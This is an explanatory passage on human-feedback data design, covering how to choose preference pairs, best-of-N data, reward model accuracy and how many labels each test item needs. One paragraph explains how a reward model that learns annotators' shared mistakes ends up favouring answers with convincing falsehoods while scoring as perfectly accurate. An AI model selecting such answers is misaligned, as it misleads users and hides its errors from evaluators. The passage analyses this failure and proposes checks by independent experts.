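A developer can also get more from each vote by choosing better pairs. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) simulated comparisons among 100 items with known values. One method paired items at random. Another, based on the Swiss system used in chess tournaments, worked in rounds and favored pairs with the highest h × (1 − h), the same factor as in the information matrix.

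Random pairing with the Bradley-Terry model needed more than 17,500 comparisons to estimate the values better than the tournament did. The researchers say the tournament saved about 86% of the comparisons, which implies it used about 2,500, but elsewhere they say it used around 550. The simulation scored each item separately, whereas a reward model learns from similar answers to other prompts, so random pairs should be less wasteful for it.

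*Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that preference pairs were more useful for training language models when the two responses had similar predicted rewards. The labels came from a simulated annotator, and the experiments treated every pair as costing the same to judge, although people may need longer when the responses are close.

Pairs that split voters almost evenly aren't always best when a model learns weights that apply to all answers. A vote also gives more information about a feature's weight when the two answers differ more in that feature. With a single feature, a vote gives the most information about the weight when about 92% of people prefer one answer, almost three times as much as a vote on a 70–30 pair.

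*Reviving The Classics* (2025) accounts for both effects by choosing the set of pairs that maximizes the determinant of the information matrix, a summary of how precisely the data determine all the weights together. This rule consistently beat the other selection methods with batches of 125 to 1,000 labels. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also optimizes the choice of pairs under a fixed budget and finds that the answers a model is most likely to give don't necessarily make the most informative comparisons.

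### Picking the best of many answers

Another approach, called best-of-N, is to generate N answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, tested this with prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, using an existing reward model as the judge. Training on 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as training on 8,192 ordinary pairs (N = 2).

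The larger N used a quarter as many pairs but required more comparisons, 30,720 instead of 8,192. Finding the best of 16 answers by comparing two at a time takes 15 comparisons, because each one eliminates one answer. Pukdee and colleagues estimate the work per pair as log₂ N, or four, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, not the number of comparisons. The method saves human work only if people can pick the best of many answers quickly, as they might with images. A project that has made all 15 comparisons could also train on them instead of keeping one pair.

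A larger N also stretches the learned rewards. In a simplified version where the rejected answer is an independent random draw, the reward difference between an answer at the 90th percentile of quality and a median one is

(N − 1) × log(0.9 / 0.5)

The difference is 0.59 at N = 2 and 8.8 at N = 16. The larger difference makes the right order easier to learn from few pairs. But nearly all the comparisons then involve excellent answers, so the model learns little about the order of mediocre ones.

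With artificial data, large N worked better for small training sets, but N = 2 matched it at about 8,000 pairs. At 131,072 pairs, N = 2 was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. On UltraFeedback, N = 2 eventually matched large N but didn't surpass it.

### Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

Most of these experiments measured accuracy on held-out pairs. But two reward models with the same accuracy can select very different answers.

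With random label errors, a reward model trained on enough pairs still learns roughly the right order. Its remaining mistakes come mostly from limited data and don't consistently favor one kind of answer. Suppose its scores equal true quality plus unrelated noise, both normally distributed, and it orders 82% of random pairs correctly. The answer it picks as the best of 16 will then be, on average, 1.49 standard deviations above mean quality. A perfect reward model would achieve 1.77.

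Shared errors are much more harmful. Suppose 10% of answers contain a convincing falsehood that makes them worse than any honest answer, but annotators miss the falsehood and prefer these answers to all others. A reward model that learns this preference is wrong whenever a pair contains exactly one such answer, which happens 18% of the time, so its true accuracy is also 82%. But when the model selects from 16 answers, at least one contains a falsehood 81% of the time, and the model will choose such an answer. On test pairs labeled by the same annotators, it would appear 100% accurate.

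More votes from the same annotators would repeat the mistake.

The available evidence suggests that a reward model's accuracy on one benchmark is an unreliable guide to its performance elsewhere. Liu, Zeng and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that those scoring over 90 on RewardBench didn't consistently do better on other benchmarks than those scoring about 80. They also cite several studies that found weak or negative correlations between RewardBench scores and the quality of the answers that reward models select or help train.

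A test set's design affects how well accuracy predicts these results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) compared test sets that used the same number of simulated comparisons but had different numbers of answers per prompt. More answers per prompt made accuracy a better predictor of best-of-N results, although the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. The extra answers made no significant difference for models trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm.

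These results don't separate random label errors from shared ones. A developer can look for shared errors by asking independent experts to judge the answers the reward model scores highest, since further training will encourage those answers.

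## Whether test sets need more labels per item than training sets

A wrong label in a test set can cause a correct answer to be scored as a mistake, or a mistake as correct. Dorner and Hardt (2024) point out in *Don't Label Twice* that, partly for this reason, dataset creators often collect more labels per item for testing than for training. Whether the extra labels are worth the money depends on whether the test is meant to rank models, report one model's accuracy, or measure how closely a model's answers match the spread of human opinion.

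### What random errors do to a test score

The earlier formula for disagreement with noisy labels also gives a model's test score. If the model is right on a share a of questions with two possible answers, and each label is wrong at random with probability e, then

measured accuracy = e + a × (1 − 2e)

At e = 0.1, a perfect model would score 90%. A model with a true accuracy of 90% would score 82%, and one with a true accuracy of 88% would score 80.4%. The more accurate model still scores higher on average, but both scores are too low and the gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.6.

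The next table shows how majority voting changes these scores if annotators are right 90% of the time and err independently.

| Labels per test item | Error rate of the vote | Score of the 90% model | Score of the 88% model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 82.0% | 80.4% | 1.60 |
| 3 | 2.8% | 87.8% | 85.9% | 1.89 |
| 5 | 0.9% | 89.3% | 87.3% | 1.97 |

Voting brings the scores close to their true values and restores most of the gap. But under a fixed budget it also leaves fewer test items, so the measured gap varies more by chance.

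### Single labels rank two models best

Dorner and Hardt studied which effect matters more when the goal is to find the better of two models. In their setup, a project buys a fixed number of labels, takes a majority vote of K labels on each item, and picks the model with the higher score. They proved that, for a large enough budget, the chance of picking the better model is highest at K = 1.

The table applies their model to the two models above, with a budget of 3,000 labels. It assumes that the two models make mistakes independently and counts a tie as a failure.

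| Annotator accuracy (p) | 3,000 items, one label each | 1,000 items, three labels each | 600 items, five labels each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 83.4% | 78.1% | 75.8% |
| 0.8 | 92.8% | 86.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.9 | 97.5% | 90.6% | 85.1% |

Only items on which the models disagree affect the ranking. In this example they disagree on 19.6% of items, which gives about 588 such items if each item gets one label and 196 if each gets three.

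A majority vote of three multiplies the expected gap by 1 + 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1.5. Tripling the number of items instead divides the random error in the gap by √3, or about 1.73, so single labels give the clearer comparison at every p above 0.5. For the same reason, single labels are also more useful for training when the learning method averages out random errors.

### The idea of the proof

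This comparison is approximate because it assumes the random error is always normally distributed. The usual alternative, Hoeffding's inequality, gives an upper limit on the chance of picking the wrong model, but the limit may be looser for one design than for the other. Dorner and Hardt therefore used large-deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare outcome shrinks as a sample grows.

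Let x be the probability that a test item favors the better model, y the probability that it favors the worse one, and z the probability that it favors neither. Cramér's theorem implies that the chance of the better model failing to come out ahead is at most

(2 × √(x × y) + z)^N

and that no smaller base would work for large N. In the example with p = 0.9, single labels give x = 0.106, y = 0.090 and z = 0.804, so the expression in brackets is 0.99935. A vote of three lowers it to 0.99909, which is better for one item. But the same three labels could cover three items, and 0.99935 cubed is 0.99804, which is better still.

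To prove that this always happens, Dorner and Hardt started at p = 0.5, where voting doesn't make labels more accurate and labeling more items is clearly better. They then showed that labeling more items remains better as p rises.

The theorem doesn't specify how large the budget has to be. With 3,000 labels, the formula gives an upper bound on the chance of failure of 14% for single labels and 40% for votes of three, while the actual chances are 2.5% and 9.4%. For smaller budgets, the researchers calculated exact probabilities for nearly five billion combinations of settings and found that one label per item (K = 1) was best in all of them. They conjecture that the result holds for every budget.

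The tighter limit also helps when comparing more models. Suppose the best model is right on 85% of items, its rivals on 75%, and annotators are right 75% of the time. With 1,500 items labeled once each, Cramér's theorem guarantees a 95% chance of finding the best of about 17 models, while Hoeffding's inequality can't guarantee that for even two. If the same 1,500 labels were spread three per item, Cramér's theorem would guarantee it for only three models.

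### Where the ranking result stops applying

The theorem assumes that labels are at least as accurate on items that only the better model gets right as on items that only the worse model gets right. This assumption can fail if the worse model has learned the annotators' mistakes, for example by training on labels from the same people.

Suppose the better model alone is right on 12% of items and the worse model alone on 10%. If labels are right 70% of the time on the first group and 90% on the second, the better model's expected measured lead is 0.4 × 12 − 0.8 × 10 = −3.2 points, so it appears worse. A larger test set with single labels would make this wrong conclusion more certain. Majority voting corrects the ranking in expectation, but only with at least 11 labels per item.

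Dorner and Hardt also assume that uneven difficulty doesn't weaken voting much more on the items that only the worse model gets right than on other items. More accurate labels on those items help the worse model, so if voting works poorly there and well elsewhere, voting favors the better model.

Expensive items are another exception. By the approximation above, three labels become better than one at the same item prices as in training.

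The proof covers only questions with two possible answers. Dorner and Hardt suggest that repetition might do better with more possible answers, or if a third label is collected only when the first two disagree. With two answers and a small gap between the models, collecting the third label only after a disagreement doesn't seem to be enough to make repetition the better choice. It uses 2 + 2p(1 − p) labels per item on average, and each is worth at most 90% of a single label on a new item.

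The result also depends on what counts as a right answer. Dorner and Hardt define the right answer as the one most of the annotator pool would give, so a model that shares the majority's mistakes counts as correct.

### Tests that measure the spread of opinion

Pandita and colleagues concluded that collecting more labels per item is often more effective than labeling more items. They simulated tests in which annotators disagree and a good model should reproduce the disagreement. For each item, their program takes these steps:

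1. Draw the share of people who would give each answer, using a distribution that the researchers fitted to a real dataset.
2. Draw K human labels from those shares.
3. Draw K answers from model A, using the same shares, so that A imitates people perfectly.
4. Draw K answers from model B, after replacing a portion ε of the shares with random noise.

The researchers then compared the two models on four metrics:

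- **Accuracy:** how often a model's most common answer matches the annotators' most common answer.
- **Total variation:** the sum of the absolute differences between the shares of human labels and model answers, averaged over items.
- **Wins:** the number of items on which one model has a smaller total variation than the other.
- **KL divergence:** the distance measure that Zhang and colleagues used for NLI predictions.

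The simulations covered budgets from 100 to 50,000 labels, K from 1 to 500, and ε from 0.1 to 0.4, and each was run 1,000 times. The p-value is the fraction of simulated model pairs with randomly mixed answers that differed by more than A and B did.

The five datasets cover toxic comments, the safety of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensive texts rated by people from 21 countries (D3code), and two questions about tweets on jobs. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a p-value of 0.05 or less at ε = 0.3, and the K that worked best at that budget.

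| Dataset | Accuracy | Total variation | Wins | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 120) | 2,500 (K = 1) | 1,000 (K = 200) |
| DICES | 1,000 (K = 1) | 500 (K = 80) | 1,000 (K = 20) | 1,000 (K = 300) |
| D3code | 2,500 (K = 2) | 1,000 (K = 140) | 2,500 (K = 60) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 40) | 250 (K = 1) | 250 (K = 1) |
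| Jobs, question 3 | 500 (K = 100) | 250 (K = 240) | 500 (K = 80) | 500 (K = 500) |

On every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one metric. Pandita and colleagues write that the best number of labels per item (K) was almost always above 10. In the table, it was above 10 for 13 of the 20 combinations, including every result for total variation. Accuracy worked best with one or two labels per item on four of the five datasets, which agrees with Dorner and Hardt.

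The third question about jobs, which has 12 possible answers, is the exception for accuracy. In the fitted distribution, the most common answer gets only about 27% of the labels, so a single label is a poor predictor of the majority answer. The simulation also fits this dataset badly. Its expected share for each answer differs from the real share by 8.7 percentage points on average, which is slightly more than the average answer's share.

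Some of the winning designs have very few items. For total variation, the best Toxicity design has about eight comments, and the best design for the third jobs question has one tweet. This works in the simulation because model B is noisier than model A on every item, so collecting many answers to a single item can reveal the difference between the models. Real models often differ on only a small part of the data, and a test with eight comments would probably miss that part.

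The best K also depends on whether a developer reports a p-value or a confidence interval. On the Toxicity data, total variation had the lowest p-value at K = 120 but the narrowest confidence interval at K = 5. For accuracy, the confidence intervals were narrowest at K = 1 on all five datasets.

### Human labels and model answers

In these simulations, K is both the number of human labels and the number of answers from each model. A developer pays for the human labels, but can usually sample more answers from a model very cheaply or read its probabilities instead. Pandita and colleagues didn't vary the two numbers separately, so their results don't show directly how much of the benefit comes from human labels.

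Some of the answer follows from the formulas. Suppose 70% of people call a comment toxic, and a model gives that answer with the same probability. The difference between the measured human share and the measured model share has a variance of

0.21 / human labels + 0.21 / model answers

When an item has equal numbers of human labels and model answers, half the variance comes from the model answers. Ten human labels with unlimited model answers therefore give the same precision as 20 of each. For total variation, a project that collects many answers from its models might need only about half as many human labels per item as the simulation suggests.

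For KL divergence, the model's answers may explain the whole preference for large K. The difference between two models' divergences on one item is

the sum, over answers k, of human share of k × log(model A's share of k / model B's share of k)

If the models' probabilities are known, this expression is linear in the human shares. As with cross-entropy in training, one random label then gives the right difference on average, and under a fixed budget new items reduce the error at least as much as repeated labels. If a program instead estimates a model's shares from one answer, most shares are zero, and the divergence is infinite unless the program adjusts the zeros. Collecting more answers from the model solves this problem without more human labels.

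Measuring total variation does need repeated human labels. With one human label and one model answer per item, the model that imitates people agrees with the label 58% of the time and a model that always answers "toxic" agrees 70% of the time, so the model that ignores the minority scores better. With 100 of each, the imitator has a total variation of about 0.10 and the other model about 0.60.

A developer can avoid this problem by scoring the models' probabilities with squared error. With single labels, a model that predicts 0.7 then has an average squared error of 0.21, and a model that predicts 1 has an average of 0.30. The developer can therefore use single labels to rank models even by how well they match the spread of opinion, provided the models' probabilities are available and the metric is suitable. The developer still needs repeated labels to measure how far a model is from human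 opinion on particular items.

Drawing K answers from each model also affects the accuracy results. If model A gives the majority's answer 70% of the time and model B 60% of the time, their accuracies differ by 10 points when each answers once. If the most common of 101 answers is scored instead, A is right almost every time and B about 98% of the time, so the difference nearly disappears. So part of the advantage of K = 1 for accuracy in these simulations comes from the models' answers, while in Dorner and Hardt's theorem it comes only from the labels.

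### Following individual raters

Related work suggests that reliable comparisons can take far more than 1,000 labels. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026) found that even five to ten responses per item, from people and from each model, are too few for many common metrics. *Toward a Human-Centered and Perspective-Aware Framework for Reproducible ML Evaluation* (Pandita and Homan, 2026) summarizes this work on seven datasets with numerical ratings. A test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 ratings per item, or 25,000 in total, to show a significant difference in mean absolute error.

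The models in that work probably differed less, because its main examples used distortions of 0.05 and 0.1, compared with ε = 0.3 in the table above. However, the two simulators don't add noise in exactly the same way. Neither study tested its recommendations on newly collected labels, and Pandita and Homan list such a test as future work.

These simulators also treat each item's labels as if they came from new people, but in practice one strict rater may judge hundreds of items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, resampled real ratings while keeping track of who gave each one. DICES suits this method because the same 123 people rated all 350 conversations.

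The researchers drew samples in which the same raters rated every conversation. They compared these with samples in which they drew raters separately for each conversation, which breaks the link between one person's ratings of different conversations. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result and the best K at ε = 0.3.

| Metric on DICES | Raters drawn separately for each item | Same raters for all items |
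|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5,000 (K = 40) | 5,000 (K = 40) |
| Mean absolute difference in shares | 1,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) |
| Jensen-Shannon distance between shares | 1,000 (K = 40) | 1,000 (K = 100) |

For the two measures of spread, the best K rose from 40 to 100 when the simulation followed individual raters. The experiment tested no K above 100, so the best K may be higher. In the Toxicity data, the same raters had judged batches of 20 comments. Keeping these batches together raised the budget for accuracy from 500 to 2,500 labels, but the best K stayed at 1.

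In the DICES design, K is also the total number of raters. With 1,000 labels, K = 100 means 100 people rating ten conversations, and K = 40 means 40 people rating 25. Part of the benefit of a larger K may come from having more people, because their individual habits average out better. With one label per item, a project could use up to 1,000 people, but the experiment didn't compare this design with the others while tracking individual raters.

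The follow-up also found exceptions to the rule that accuracy favors single labels. The best K for accuracy was 40 on DICES, compared with 1 in the earlier simulation, and 100 on D3code. The theorem still holds because it covers only models that give one fixed answer, whereas each simulated model again answered by majority vote over K draws. But the results show that the best K can depend heavily on how a simulation represents a model.

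### Reporting how accurate a model is

A regulator or customer may want to know whether a model is right on at least 90% of items, and for this a correct ranking isn't enough. If a project knows the error rate of its labels, it can correct a score by reversing the earlier formula:

true accuracy = (measured accuracy − e) / (1 − 2e)

A measured accuracy of 82% becomes 90% when corrected with e = 0.1. Using e = 0.08 by mistake gives 88.1%, so an error of two points in e causes an error of about two points in the result.

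A project can estimate e from repeated labels. If annotators err independently, a disagreement rate of 18% implies e = 0.1. The table compares three ways to allocate 4,000 labels when testing a model that is right 90% of the time. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error after correcting the score.

| Design | Average score before correction | Margin after correction |
|---|---|---|
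| 3,000 items once, 1,000 of them a second time | 82.0% | 2.0 points |
| 1,333 items, three labels each | 87.8% | 1.9 points |
| 800 items, five labels each | 89.3% | 2.2 points |

Repeated and single labeling are now almost equally precise, but repeated labeling makes the result less dependent on the correction. Without the correction, the reported score is on average 0.7 points too low with five votes per item and 8 points too low with single labels.

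None of these designs can reveal mistakes that all annotators share, because such mistakes don't raise the disagreement rate.

Some scores are also much more sensitive than accuracy to label errors, as with the single grades on tuning photographs in the retina study by Gulshan and colleagues. Tests for anything rare have a similar problem. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard and raters are wrong 13% of the time. Single labels will correctly mark about nine of the ten lizards, but will also mark about 129 other images as lizards.

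Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this problem in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* when testing methods that describe what single neurons in image networks respond to. For an explanation such as "lizard," Mechanical Turk workers marked which images contained a lizard, and the researchers calculated how strongly those labels correlated with the neuron's activity. Paying three people to label every image for one explanation would have cost about $600.

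The researchers reduced the cost in two ways. They showed workers more of the images that strongly activated the neuron or seemed to contain the concept, then weighted the results to correct for this selection. They also combined the human labels with a prior probability using Bayes' rule. One version of the prior was 1% for every image, and the other came from SigLIP, a model that estimates how well an image matches a text.

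With a prior of 1%, one positive label raises the probability of a lizard to only 6%, two raise it to 31%, and three to 75%. If the prior is instead a SigLIP estimate of 50%, one positive label raises it to 87%. A second human label therefore adds less when a model's prediction is already useful.

To find the best number of raters, Oikarinen and colleagues collected nine labels on each of 300 images for five neurons, then repeatedly sampled smaller sets of labels. For most budgets, one rater per image gave the lowest error with the SigLIP prior, and two raters gave the lowest error with the 1% prior. For the full study, they chose 90 images with two raters each, at $0.72 per explanation. They expected the estimated correlation to be off by about 12% with the SigLIP prior and 16% with the 1% prior.

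The choice of K is based on only five neurons, all with clear concepts such as lizards. Still, the study is a counterexample to the idea that an accurate absolute score requires many labels per item, because choosing informative images and modeling label errors made one or two labels per image enough.

### One vote or five in a regression

Social scientists often use labels as regression outcomes to study how something varies, such as whether hate speech is more common on one platform than on another. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) simulated such a study with 2,000 texts in three categories. They used 500 human judgments to collect either one vote for each of 500 texts or five votes for each of 100 texts, with the most common answer as the outcome.

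With human labels alone, the root-mean-square error of the estimated regression slopes was 3.8 percentage points for the one-vote design and 8.2 for the five-vote design. Adding predictions from simulated language models changed both errors only slightly when the researchers used the predicted probabilities and trained the correction on the human labels.

Wang and Li warn that this isn't a direct comparison, because the two designs estimate different quantities. Voting exaggerates differences between groups of texts, so a slope of 0.18 for single votes becomes about 0.25 for the most common vote of five. All the slopes grow by about 40%, but the error is 2.2 times as large, so the larger scale explains only part of the increase. The rest comes mainly from having fewer texts. Having a fifth as many texts would multiply the error by √5, or about 2.24, if voting didn't reduce the variation in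 outcomes.

A researcher who wants to know how individual judgments vary can average the five votes instead of taking the most common one. This keeps the original slopes and uses all the votes. By the variance formula for a mean, the error would be about 4.3 points, much closer to the 3.8 for single labels but still slightly worse. If the researcher wants to study what a panel of five would decide, the five-vote design is appropriate despite its larger error, because single votes don't measure the panel's decision.

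### Dividing a budget between training and testing

The number of labels per test item also affects how much money is left for training. Suppose a project can buy 12,000 labels in total, its annotators are right 90% of the time, and the goal is a 97.5% chance of correctly ranking the 90% and 88% models from the earlier example.

| Labels per test item | Labels needed for the test | Labels left for training |
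|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| 3 | about 6,500 | about 5,500 |
| 5 | about 10,000 | about 2,000 |

A project that follows the custom of collecting several labels per test item could therefore lose much of its training data without ranking its models any more reliably. That loss matters little if the learning curve has already flattened at 5,500 items.

Smaller differences take many more labels to detect. With single labels, ranking a 90% model above an 89% model equally reliably takes about 11,400 labels, nearly the whole budget. Fewer labels are enough if the two models make many of the same mistakes. Suppose only the better model is right on 3% of items, and only the worse model is right on 1%. The true gap is again two points, but the test needs only about 660 labels.

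A developer with two finished models can save more by running both on unlabeled items first and paying for labels only where their answers differ. In the original example, this would take about 588 labels instead of 3,000. The resulting test set can rank those two models, but it isn't a representative sample for measuring accuracy or comparing a third model.

For a test set that will be used to evaluate many models, Dorner and Hardt recommend first collecting several labels per item on a small sample, using the disagreements to improve the instructions and the choice of annotators, and then labeling each item in the main test set once. A project that will also publish absolute scores can add second labels to a random part of the test set to estimate e. Many labels per item are needed only to report how people divide on those items.

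If the same people label the training and test data, a project may do better to pay independent experts to label a few hundred test items than to buy more labels from the same annotators. Otherwise, a model that has learned the annotators' shared mistakes is marked correct for repeating them.
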